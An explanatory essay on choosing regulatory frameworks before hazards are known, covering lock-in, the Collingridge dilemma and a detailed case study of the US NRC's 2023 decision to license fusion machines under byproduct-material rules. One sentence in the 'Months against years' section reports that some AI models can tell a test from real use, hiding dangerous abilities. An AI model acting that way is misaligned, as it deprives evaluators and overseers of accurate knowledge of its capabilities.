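# Choosing a regulatory framework for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

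## What it means to choose a framework before the hazards are known

When a new technology appears, a government can apply an existing law to it, write a new law, or leave it alone until people know more. The government often has to decide before anyone has built the technology at scale or measured its harms. Rules made at that stage are called anticipatory regulation. In 2023, for instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to treat future fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like nuclear reactors, although nobody had yet built a fusion power plant.

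A government chooses a framework, which is the statute, agency and rules it uses to regulate a technology. US aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration and its rules for pilots and aircraft together make up one framework. A trigger is the legal test for whether a product or activity falls under a framework. If a rule covers every drone heavier than 250 grams, weight is the trigger.

A regulatory trigger can depend on how a thing was made or on what it is or does. A process-based trigger covers a maize plant because a laboratory inserted a gene into it. A product-based trigger would cover the same plant because it tolerates a weedkiller, whether it came from a laboratory or from ordinary breeding. AI regulation involves a similar choice between targeting techniques and targeting capabilities. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book by the AI governance scholar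 Matthijs Maas, reports that he prefers to focus on capabilities. He is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because techniques tend to have both good and bad uses or do not correspond to any particular harm.

### What comes with the choice

The choice of framework has important consequences, beginning with which agency acts. Aviation officials know a great deal about collisions but have had little reason to learn about cameras over back gardens, so if they are put in charge of drones, they will probably write rules about collisions.

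Choosing a framework also means choosing who bears the burden of proof. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, describes two kinds of arrangement that companies and governments were developing for AI. Some call for specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk turns up, while others require developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a new model. The difference matters most when little is known about the risks, because the first kind lets a developer carry on until somebody finds a problem, while the second makes it wait until it can show that the risk is small. Modern nuclear regulation leans toward the second. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them recommends "affirmative safety", the nuclear principle that developers must show that their activities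 keep certain risks below predetermined limits.

Regulatory frameworks differ in whether they require approval before deployment. A drug company needs permission before it sells a new medicine, whereas a furniture maker can sell a chair first and deal with the authorities later if it collapses. Liability rules differ too. Nuclear liability law, as Hatz describes it, often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much the operator owes, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A company whose machine is not classified as a nuclear plant may face ordinary accident claims with no such limit.

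Leaving a technology alone has similar consequences, because general law still applies to it and anyone who wants a restriction has to make the case. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson describes this as the normal American position, under which research and new products may go ahead unless society has a well-established and compelling reason to stop them.

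### Guidance, rules and statutes

How hard a framework is to change depends a good deal on the kind of document it is written in. The lightest kind in US law is guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. An agency can issue or withdraw guidance faster than a rule, with fewer staff and less public involvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). Guidance generally lacks the force of law, but companies may feel that they have to follow it anyway, and a federal appeals court once found that an environmental guidance document had legal consequences despite its standard disclaimer.

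A rule, or regulation, has the force of law. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. To undo the rule, the agency must repeat this procedure. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), it must also give good reasons for the change, address earlier factual findings that conflict with it, and consider "serious reliance interests", meaning the plans and investments people made because the old rule existed. Those interests tend to grow, so a rule usually gets harder to withdraw the longer it has been in force.

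A statute is harder still to change because only the legislature can do it. In the United States, that takes a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Congress can also cancel an agency's rule or refuse to fund it. A federal statute can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

A government unsure of the hazards can easily fix guidance as it learns more, but guidance is also easy to undo. Executive orders, which a president signs alone, can be reversed with each change of administration. George W. Bush issued one in 2007 that put important guidance documents under central review, Barack Obama revoked it, Donald Trump brought back similar requirements in 2019, and Joe Biden revoked those in January 2021. Neither a company planning a plant that will run for thirty years nor the people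 who live next to it can rely on such a policy.

### How a first choice gets stuck

Lock-in occurs when a first regulatory choice has become hard or slow to change, even when new evidence counts against it. Suppose a rule requires a concrete wall two metres thick, every firm builds one, and research then shows that half a metre would do. The firms that have paid for their walls now have a reason to keep the rule, because it makes newcomers pay as well.

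If those firms press the agency to keep the thick wall for their own benefit, and it does, the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People often forget that capture requires a departure from the public interest. An industry that asks for a lighter rule and gets it has not necessarily captured the regulator, since the lighter rule may be the right one.

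One option is a reopening clause, which requires the choice of framework to be reconsidered if stated conditions change. For example, the law might require the agency to reconsider a licensing scheme once ten plants have run for five years, or immediately after a leak above a stated size. Another option is a hybrid approach, which applies light rules to low-hazard designs and strict rules to high-hazard ones, based on stated criteria such as the amount of radioactive material on site. The government then doesn't have to choose one framework for the whole technology, though it still has to decide what separates low hazard from high.

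### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument.

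His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Seventy years later these problems were obvious, but change had become hard. Part of the reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson stresses the political obstacle of people who, by the time the harm is clear, have an interest in keeping the technology going.

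Rules become hard to change, as do the technologies Collingridge wrote about. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue from the history of the internet that early governance choices, like early design choices, can shape a system for a long time. Early regulatory mistakes are therefore harder to correct than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because a rule that is easy to impose may be very hard to remove ten years later.

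A serious objection is that the dilemma treats knowledge as something people either have or lack. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that people have partial knowledge of most technologies. Nobody in 1990 could predict every effect of electric cars, but forecasters could predict them far better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the petrol car. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

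History gives the objection some support. Parson finds that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over forty years involved technologies that did harm in familiar ways, even when the technologies were new. As he puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." The painful cases came when scientists discovered an unfamiliar kind of harm, such as the damage to the ozone layer from refrigerant gases that everyone had thought benign. On this view, a regulator should worry less about how new a machine is and more about how well anyone understands the harm it could do to people.

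That refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, but it is less reassuring about AI. Parson lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where the harm depends heavily on how people use a general ability and a poorly drawn legal boundary is easy to evade. He says researchers evaded early attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work in this way.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. His main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. Croy has a good reply to this too. Keeping decisions correctable costs money, and without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any pollution to monitor. Reopening clauses have the same weakness, because somebody has to specify in advance which conditions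 would reopen the question, using the same poor information as everybody else. A fixed review date avoids some of this problem, since it doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

### Too strict and too lax

A government that chooses a framework before the hazards are known can make two mistakes. It can regulate a fairly harmless technology strictly and lose or delay its benefits, or regulate a dangerous one lightly and let people get hurt. Decision theorists assign numbers to how likely and how harmful each mistake is, but some of the difference between them is clear without calculation.

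The harm from a rule that is too lax tends to become visible eventually, though sometimes too late to reverse. An overly strict rule does harm that is much harder to see, because it consists of things that did not happen. If the rule keeps companies from building certain AI systems, it also prevents them from accumulating the operating record that could prove the systems safe and show that the rule was too strict.

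Nuclear power shows how large the hidden harm of strict rules can be. Parson cites an estimate of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, on top of roughly 35 people who died soon after it. He compares this with an estimate by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, that pollution from coal-fired power killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Both are statistical estimates, and the one for Chernobyl has varied widely. If strict rules keep a reactor from opening and a coal plant runs in its place, an assessment of those rules should include the deaths from the coal plant's pollution. This doesn't show that nuclear rules were too strict, since their strictness may be part of why there were so few accidents.

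Political pressure is uneven as well, and in most fields it favours regulation that is too lax. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. Where the public already dreads the technology, as with nuclear power, the pressure can instead favour regulation that is too strict.

### Months against years

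Laws and proposals about AI often use the terms "training compute" and "capability threshold". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes it a convenient trigger for extra duties, but it only indirectly measures what the model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which extra duties begin. For instance, a law might require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon.

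Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advise legislators to provide a way to change both the number and, if needed, what it measures, because AI capabilities advance quickly. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

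Rules move more slowly, although how much more slowly is in dispute. A 2009 study of 16 rules by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from the first official notice to the final rule, leaving out the effect of lawsuits. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few very slow cases raise an average but barely change a median. Agencies can also speed up the process. GAO found in 2026 that they had expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19, and that for 41 of them they invoked "good cause", an exception that lets them skip the usual public comment. But all these figures apply only where a statute already gives some agency the power to act. For a new kind of technology there may be no such statute,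 and Congress would have to pass one first.

Legal scholars call this mismatch the "pacing problem", a term that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies to AI alongside Collingridge's dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed. AI is also harder to assess than the car of 1908 because, as they describe, some models can tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed even when somebody is looking for it.

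### Arguing from other technologies

Since no mature AI law has a record to study, we can look instead at technologies that governments had to decide how to regulate early, and for which some of the results are known. These include fusion, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), engineered crops and drones. The rules for recombinant DNA came early and were later relaxed. Drones came under laws written for aeroplanes. Crops are perhaps the most valuable case, because the United States used its existing laws while Europe wrote a new one.

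That last comparison is about as close as history gets to an experiment, but it is only a rough one, because Europe and the United States differ in much besides their crop laws. Most cases have no comparison at all. Hatz collects other limits from the nuclear literature, including that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, that a single case is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased. The choice of cases also adds bias, because people remember the technologies that somebody thought to worry about early. A list of those technologies would have left out the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

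An analogy can show that something is possible, such as an agency relaxing a strict rule once the evidence came in, and how it happened. It cannot show how likely the same thing is for AI, which is software, moves faster and is mostly controlled by private companies. Hatz argues that such differences do not spoil the comparison, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is partly right, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no comparison can fail. Each comparison therefore needs a check on whether the same mechanism would apply to AI. For example, if firms once defended a bad rule because they had already paid for concrete construction, it matters whether AI companies would have comparable upfront costs.

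Good outcomes also need careful interpretation. In the 1970s, scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, assessed the danger and went ahead under new laboratory precautions. The catastrophe some of them had feared did not happen. Parson counts this as a success of risk management but concedes that it could also be read as a dangerous step that happened to turn out well.

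## Fusion in the United States: reactor or particle accelerator?

Today's nuclear power plants release energy by splitting uranium atoms, a process called fission. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a framework for fusion power plants in April 2023, it had two existing ones to draw on. One was the law for fission reactors. The other covered radioactive material in hospitals, factories and laboratories, including material from particle accelerators, machines that speed up charged particles with electric and magnetic fields. All five commissioners chose the second, although their staff and their safety advisers had both recommended a hybrid of the two.

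### What is dangerous about a fusion machine

Most designs fuse deuterium, a stable form of hydrogen, with tritium, a radioactive one. The machine heats the fuel into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles, and uses magnets to hold it in a vacuum. If air leaks in or the magnets fail, the plasma cools and fusion stops. The machine contains no uranium or plutonium and cannot have a runaway chain reaction, and nobody in the American debate disputed these facts.

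They disagreed about the radioactive material that remains. Tritium seeps through hot metal and can get into drinking water. Fusing it with deuterium releases fast neutrons, which make the steel around the plasma radioactive (activation). The plasma also wears away the inner wall and leaves radioactive dust. Activated metal keeps giving off heat after the machine shuts down, and this "decay heat" can melt the core of a fission reactor when its cooling fails. An experiment that fires in short pulses produces little of any of these, but a power plant running day and night would produce far more, and they disagreed about how much more.

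### Two definitions that could both fit

Fission reactors are "utilization facilities" under the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 statute that still governs civilian nuclear power. Congress defined the term broadly, to cover any device, other than a weapon, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) determines by rule to be "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy" in amounts that matter to national defence or in a way that could affect public health and safety. Atomic energy includes energy from "nuclear transformation", and fusion transforms nuclei. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, which explains his vote, notes that the drafters chose the broad wording partly so that the NRC's predecessor could regulate fusion.

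The phrase "by rule" means that a fusion machine does not become a utilization facility until the Commission makes a rule classifying it as one. The Commission's existing rule covered only machines that sustain a fission chain reaction and one facility driven by an accelerator.

The other category is "byproduct material". Since 2005 it has included any material "made radioactive by use of a particle accelerator" and produced or extracted for commercial, medical or research use. Fusion fits this category only if a fusion machine is an accelerator and its radioactive material has such a use. The NRC's staff tried to show both in a preliminary paper, *Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022).

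NRC rules describe an accelerator as a machine that speeds up charged particles in a vacuum and discharges radiation into some medium, usually at energies above one million electron volts. A fusion machine heats a plasma, which makes its particles move faster, so the NRC staff counted heating as acceleration. Most of the plasma stays below one million electron volts, but the particles released by the fusion reaction exceed it. The radioactive material must also be produced for a use, such as a commercial one. Many plants would make tritium for their own fuel, which clearly meets this requirement. Steel that becomes radioactive inside the machine is a harder case because it is an unintended by-product. The staff noted that incidental material would qualify if the operator sold it to another licence holder, but this left the status of steel without a buyer somewhat uncertain. Congress resolved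 the uncertainty in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

Neither definition fitted fusion neatly, and the 1954 drafters' intentions favoured the reactor category. But the two categories had very different consequences. Only the NRC can license a utilization facility, which also comes with mandatory hearings, limits on foreign ownership and a federal accident liability scheme. States can license byproduct material if they have an agreement with the NRC, and there were 39 of these "Agreement States" in early 2023.

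The byproduct rules, known as Part 30, also cover a wide range of equipment, from portable gauges to panoramic irradiators, which sterilise goods with one to five million curies of radioactive cobalt. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) The NRC licensed irradiators case by case from the 1960s and gave them their own rules only in 1993.

### Waiting, then a deadline

In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asserted jurisdiction over commercial fusion devices whenever they mattered to national defence or could affect public health and safety. It then told its staff to wait until commercial use became more predictable before putting much effort into a framework. This policy took little work, and it settled who was in charge without committing anyone to rules for machines that had not yet been built.

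Congress ended the wait in 2019 with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which ordered the NRC to finish a framework for advanced nuclear reactors by 31 December 2027 and counted fusion reactors among them. The framework had to be "technology-inclusive", meaning able to handle many kinds of design. In *NRC Looks Ahead to Licensing Fusion Energy*, a paper from the Breakthrough Institute think tank, Smith, Lloveras and Stein (2023) argue that Congress had fission in mind when it set the date and should give fusion longer. They have a point, because the deadline meant that the NRC had to write its rules before it could learn much, if anything, from a working fusion plant.

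The Commission asked its staff for options in October 2020. After six public meetings, the staff set out three options in a preliminary paper in September 2022 and kept them in the final version, SECY-23-0001, in January 2023.

Option 1 would treat fusion machines as utilization facilities. Option 2 would license them under the byproduct rules, with a short new rule to add definitions and set application requirements. Option 3, the hybrid approach, would assign each design to one of the two frameworks by criteria such as the amount of tritium on site or the dose an accident could give to people off site.

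The staff recognized that the hybrid's criteria would be hard to write for so many technologies and fuels, and that companies would not know at first which rules applied to them. They had also considered a single set of fusion rules that grew stricter with the hazard, but dropped it as a separate option because Part 30 could already work in much the same way.

### The advisory committee's letter

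The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of nuclear experts, advises the Commission independently of its staff. It reviewed the preliminary paper in October 2022 and objected to much of it in a letter, *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022).

The committee thought a byproduct licence, with its lighter rules, was appropriate for small machines if the facility held less than about 10 grams of "active" tritium and activation stayed minimal. It suggested an activation ceiling of 0.1 displacements per atom, a unit that measures the average number of times neutrons have knocked each atom of the metal out of place. It recommended the hybrid for anything more hazardous and wanted work on the exact criteria to begin at once.

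The committee described the choice as "a classic decision analysis problem in the face of large uncertainties". Reactor rules could over-regulate many facilities, while byproduct rules might not require designers to analyse safety thoroughly enough for the NRC to judge whether the public was protected. The committee also expected that if the NRC kept adding requirements to the byproduct rules (Part 30) as the machines grew, it would end up with a "patchwork" that looked like the reactor rules anyway.

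In the sharpest part of its letter, the committee challenged the staff's factual claims. The staff had written that fusion's radiological hazards were much lower than those of today's large reactors, and that accidents would add a risk to the public ranging from negligible to a fraction of the limits for workers. The committee replied that nobody could make such claims categorically about a full-scale power plant, and cited an American study from 1989, a large European assessment from 1995 and a Department of Energy safety standard from 1996. The staff had cited the same European assessment for its more reassuring finding that a fusion machine would not melt even if it lost all its cooling.

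According to the committee, a plant fusing deuterium and tritium would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium for each gigawatt of heat it produced over a year. The committee inferred from this that the active inventory would be "at or near the kilogram level", though it admitted that the exact figure depended on plasma physics that was still highly uncertain. It also calculated that an accident would have to release less than about 50 grams of tritium to avoid the need to evacuate neighbours.

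The committee put decay heat in the parts nearest the plasma, such as the armour facing it, at up to one megawatt per cubic metre, about the same as in an ordinary fission reactor. Material deeper in the structure gives off as little as a hundredth of that. The committee concluded that the heat has to be managed, and that whether anything melts depends on the design.

The staff answered on 7 November, in the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022). They expected a commercial plant to hold less than 100 grams of tritium, with 0.1 gram or less in the vacuum chamber, because companies were planning smaller machines than the old studies had assumed. Based on information from the developers, they also expected an accident to give people offsite a dose below 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

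The staff came to support the committee's preferred option. SECY-23-0001 recommended the hybrid, in two phases: license the first machines under Part 30, then write criteria for regulating more hazardous ones under the reactor rules. Options 2 and 3 therefore began the same way but differed over whether to commit to writing those criteria.

The staff also moved away from the committee on safety. In September they had concluded that every commercial fusion system then known could affect public health and safety, which is one of the statute's tests for a utilization facility. By January, in a passage that Smith and colleagues quote, they thought near-term devices "unlikely to meet the public health and safety criterion". The machines had not changed in those four months, so the staff had presumably decided that the statute requires more than a small effect.

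### The commissioners' reasons

The commissioners had heard evidence for both sides at the NRC's *Briefing on Regulatory Approaches for Fusion Energy Devices* (2022). Richard Hawryluk of the Department of Energy, who had run tritium experiments at Princeton in the 1990s, told them that the rules for fission plants were not well suited to fusion, and that tritium accounts for most of what an accident could release. Kathryn McCarthy of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that fusion "is not yet at the demonstration stage", unlike most advanced fission designs. In their slides, the NRC staff listed as a weakness of the byproduct rules that larger and more hazardous facilities "may require a different framework".

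Annie Caputo voted first, on 7 February 2023, and unusually made her vote public at once. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion* that she called the byproduct framework "logical, efficient, safe". Smith and colleagues report that she thought the hybrid would leave developers uncertain, and that too much about commercial fusion was unknown to write such a rule yet. She conceded that Part 30 might not be appropriate for some future designs.

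Wright argued that regulation should be in proportion to the risk it removes. Any fusion system with six characteristics, he wrote, belonged under the byproduct framework. In paraphrase:

- It contains no fissionable material, so a fission chain reaction is impossible.
- In an accident, it stops producing energy and radioactive material without anyone intervening.
- After shutdown, the structures that hold radioactive material need no active cooling to stay intact.
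- A credible accident, or sabotage, would give a person offsite less than 1 rem.
- Fusion cannot continue without working equipment such as magnets, vacuum pumps and fuel injectors.
- The system does not use or make the materials for nuclear weapons, and nobody could readily adapt it to do so on a worrying scale.

In this list, the absence of fissionable material and the need for working equipment follow from basic physics and from what companies were planning to build. But the claims about cooling and accident doses are engineering predictions that the committee had said nobody could make for power plants in general. The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade group, had made similar claims to the NRC in 2022.

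The claim about weapons had the least support. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, another of the vote explanations, Bradley Crowell pointed out that the staff had expressly not analysed whether someone could adapt a fusion machine to make weapons material. Neutrons from fusion can turn uranium into plutonium if an operator puts uranium near the plasma. Crowell asked the staff to take up the question when they wrote the rule, and he noted that waste was also unresolved. He still voted for Option 2, because he thought that writing criteria at that stage would create uncertainty that could needlessly hold back the technology, and because the staff had persuaded him that Part 30 could scale up in areas such as security and emergency planning.

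Christopher Hanson, the chair, also focused mainly on certainty, and wanted the NRC to give "as much regulatory certainty as possible given what we know today". Three weeks before the decision, a committee of state regulators, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (2023), had made a practical case for certainty. It expected companies to start with a research machine, turn it into a demonstration and then into a power plant. Under a hybrid, a facility might have to change its licence partway through, and in an Agreement State it would change regulators too. This problem was real, although the directors had a stake in the decision because the hybrid would have taken the largest plants away from the states.

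Hanson and Crowell voted on 31 March, and the Commission issued its order on 13 April. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023), Wright marked only "approved", while the other four commissioners marked both "approved" and "disapproved", apparently because they approved Option 2 and rejected the staff's recommendation.

### How much tritium?

A footnote in the NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the rule it proposed after the vote, gives the figures needed to compare the committee's 10 grams with the companies' plans. ITER, a large international fusion experiment under construction in France, is expected to hold at most 4,000 grams of tritium, which the NRC equates with about 40 million curies, so one gram is about 10,000 curies. Companies told the NRC that they expect 5 to 10 million curies in their designs. That is about 500 to 1,000 grams, or 50 to 100 times the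 committee's ceiling.

| Figure | Tritium | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed ceiling for byproduct rules | under 10 g | active inventory | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |
| Largest release without evacuation | about 50 g | what escapes | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |
| Staff's expectation for a commercial plant, 2022 | under 100 g | whole plant | NRC |
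| Companies' expectations, 2026 | about 500 to 1,000 g | whole site | NRC |
| Expected in a deuterium-tritium power plant | about 1,000 g | active inventory | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |

The multiple of 50 to 100 overstates the gap, because the companies' figure appears to cover all tritium on site, including what is in storage, while the committee's ceiling covers only active inventory. The committee did not define "active inventory", but it seems to have meant tritium moving through the machine and its fuel-processing equipment, where an accident could more easily release it. A plant with 1,000 grams on site could in principle keep most of it in sealed containers.

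To stay under 10 grams of active tritium, though, such a plant would have to keep 99% of its stock out of circulation. At the committee's rate, a machine producing 500 megawatts of heat burns about 77 grams a day. It seems unlikely to manage that with less than 10 grams in circulation unless its fuel system is extremely fast. Machines that run on other fuels might need much less tritium.

The same arithmetic suggests that the staff's 2022 estimate was too low. A 500-megawatt plant holding less than 100 grams would have little more than a day's fuel on site. By 2026, the companies' figures were at least five to ten times higher than the staff had expected.

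This doesn't prove that a plant would be dangerous. Its 5 to 10 million curies of tritium would be not far above the amount of cobalt in the largest irradiators, and Part 30 covered those for decades. Tritium's radiation is also much weaker than cobalt's. But tritium escapes easily, while the cobalt is solid metal in sealed rods. If a plant held 10 grams of tritium, releasing all of it would still be well below the committee's 50-gram limit for evacuation. If it held 1,000 grams, an accident that released 5% would reach that limit, so safety would depend on how well the operator had divided up and contained the tritium.

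### What "near-term" means, and what reopens the question

The commissioners and the staff spoke constantly of "near-term" fusion. The NRC explained in its 2026 proposal that the term refers to machines with certain physical characteristics, not to a particular timeframe. The proposal lists five characteristics, which closely match Wright's but leave out the one about weapons material. A machine built in 2050 could therefore count as near-term, and one built in 2028 would not if it needed active cooling after shutdown. Smith and colleagues, however, read the term as covering machines that companies hoped to deploy through the 2030s.

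Defining the category by characteristics has a clear advantage, since the danger depends on the machine rather than the year. But the category also never expires. If the NRC had tied it to the 2030s, somebody would have had to reconsider it when the decade ended.

The Commission relied on a clause for reopening its decision if more hazardous designs emerged. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2023), the order that records the decision, the staff should notify the Commission and recommend "appropriate action as needed" if a design they expect to see poses hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies". They make that judgment in consultation with the Agreement States.

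The wording comes almost entirely from Crowell's vote. Wright had proposed a more definite test, under which the staff would return to the Commission whenever they identified a design that lacked the six characteristics. A design either needs active cooling or does not, whereas people can argue for years about whether a hazard is "sufficiently" greater. The order specifies no tritium quantity, dose or review date. It also directs the staff to consult the states, which would lose their authority over any machine that the Commission reclassified as a utilization facility. Some states might be glad to give up a difficult plant, and Crowell wanted them to have that choice, but others will have hired and trained people to regulate fusion.

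### Who was right in 2023?

The committee was right about the hazards. It based its tritium estimate on how much fuel a power plant burns, while the staff relied on what developers had told them. Sindelar, Babineau and colleagues at two national laboratories also expected plants producing up to 500 megawatts of heat to have kilograms of tritium in process (*Assessment of Challenges for Tritium Accountancy and Control in Fusion Energy Systems*, 2023). In 2024 two members of the NRC's staff formally dissented from the draft rule on similar grounds, writing that fusion plants could have hazards "significantly beyond those of particle accelerators" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors*, 2024).

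The commissioners still had the better argument about what to do, though the question was closer than their unanimous vote suggests. The committee's other ceiling, on activation, helps show why. It was 0.1 displacements per atom, which the committee equated with 0.01 megawatt-years of neutrons per square metre of wall. At one megawatt per square metre, which is in the range that power-plant designers assume, a machine would pass that ceiling in under four days. With these numbers, the hybrid would have applied light rules to experiments and reactor rules to practically every plant that fuses deuterium and tritium. Yet the committee thought that reactor rules could over-regulate many facilities, and it said that the lack of detailed designs and operating experience made it difficult to reach an informed decision on a complete framework.

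Starting with Part 30 let the NRC gain that experience on small machines first. The NRC can attach extra conditions to a byproduct licence, and it can write special rules later, as it did for irradiators, although that took about thirty years. Smith and colleagues proposed much the same approach for fusion, using Part 30 at first and writing dedicated rules as the industry grows.

The committee's best reply is that byproduct rules may not require designers to do enough safety analysis, in which case the NRC would learn less from the early machines than it hoped. That is a good reason to set a firm threshold for stricter review, but the Commission could have done so without choosing the hybrid. It could have approved Option 2 and told the staff to return when a company proposed more than a stated amount of active tritium, or when a design lacked one of Wright's characteristics. Companies would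 have had a little less certainty than Hanson wanted to give them, but the vague clause does not give them much either. In April 2023, a company planning to keep a kilogram of tritium on site could not tell from the order whether its plant would lead the Commission to reopen the question.

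## Who pushed for the fusion decision, and how it became law

Fusion companies had asked for certainty well before the commissioners voted. In its 2020 slides *Building the Fusion Economy*, the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group that then had 22 member companies, called for a legislative and regulatory framework that "explicitly and permanently removes fusion energy" from the federal approach to fission plants. It also named the rules it wanted instead, including the byproduct rules in Part 30. The association got them in 2023, and Congress wrote part of the decision into statute a year later, though it is less clear whether the decision is permanent.

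### What the companies asked for

Fusion companies held different positions at first. Helion, a leading company in Washington State that hopes to open a fusion power plant in 2028, wrote to the NRC early in the process to propose a "graded approach". Because fusion designs varied so widely, Helion suggested a series of regulatory tiers, based on the premise that fusion devices resemble accelerators more than fission reactors.

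By August 2022, a month before the staff published their preliminary paper, the association was arguing against any mixture. It told the NRC that combining old and new frameworks would take complicated rulemaking, delay the first American plants and perhaps send companies abroad. It wanted Part 30 with almost no changes. In its view, federal accident insurance, long licensing procedures and limits on foreign investment had no relevance to fusion. (The insurance scheme also limits an operator's liability, so the companies were giving up a protection along with the burden.)

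The association's best argument was that nobody had run a complete fusion power plant, so rules written for one in 2022 might fit badly and need rewriting. It suggested that the NRC consider adding fusion rules within Part 30 once the first commercial plants had operated for a significant time. It did not suggest reconsidering whether Part 30 was the right place for the largest machines.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, and Helion also each wrote to the NRC on their own behalf about whether fusion machines could matter to national defence, and Crowell cited both letters when he voted. Helion thought the existing export controls on civilian goods with military uses were the right model. Commonwealth wrote again on 10 March 2023, while the commissioners were still voting. Hanson (2023) replied five days after the decision and encouraged the company to stay engaged while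 the staff wrote the rule.

Members of Congress pressed in the same direction. According to Hogan Lovells' *Senators call for the NRC to develop differentiated fusion regulation*, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee wrote to the NRC on 18 August 2022. They encouraged a framework based on the rules for fusion research machines and offered to help expand the NRC's authority if necessary.

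On 8 February 2023, four members of the House Fusion Energy Caucus, two from each party, wrote to Hanson to oppose the hybrid approach. Lori Trahan, Donald Beyer, Jay Obernolte and Chuck Fleischmann argued that it would confuse an already complex system and could delay commercial fusion. They thought the Atomic Energy Act already allowed the byproduct approach, but asked the Commission to tell Congress if the Act's wording prevented it. Like the association, they warned that companies might leave for countries with clearer rules, such as Britain.

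The industry had plenty of access to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Between January 2021 and June 2022, the NRC held six public meetings on fusion, and it co-sponsored a workshop with the Department of Energy and the association. The transcript of the commissioners' briefing in November 2022 lists Helion's general counsel and Commonwealth's chief executive among the speakers. It also lists Andrew Proffitt as a project manager on the NRC's staff. In 2024 someone of that name, presumably the same person, wrote to the NRC as Helion's regulatory policy lead. Moves between US agencies and the industries they regulate are common and not improper in themselves.

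It is hard to tell how much any of this changed the result. Caputo had voted for the byproduct rules the day before the House members wrote. Several commissioners rejected the hybrid because it would leave developers uncertain, which was also the industry's complaint. We would expect this overlap whether the lobbying worked or the argument was a good one.

### The states had reasons of their own

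State regulators also supported the byproduct approach, and they had reasons independent of the industry's. They had licensed laboratory fusion machines for more than 25 years. A committee of the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (2023) told the commissioners about SHINE, a company in Wisconsin that makes medical isotopes. The NRC regulates SHINE's production facility, while the state regulates the gauges and radiography equipment that contractors use on the same site. The committee saw no clear safety benefit in having two regulators on one property, and it feared that the hybrid approach would cause similar confusion.

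It also argued that a single regulator would learn more by following a machine from its first experiments to full power, and that states would find it hard to invest in fusion staff if they did not know which machines they would keep regulating.

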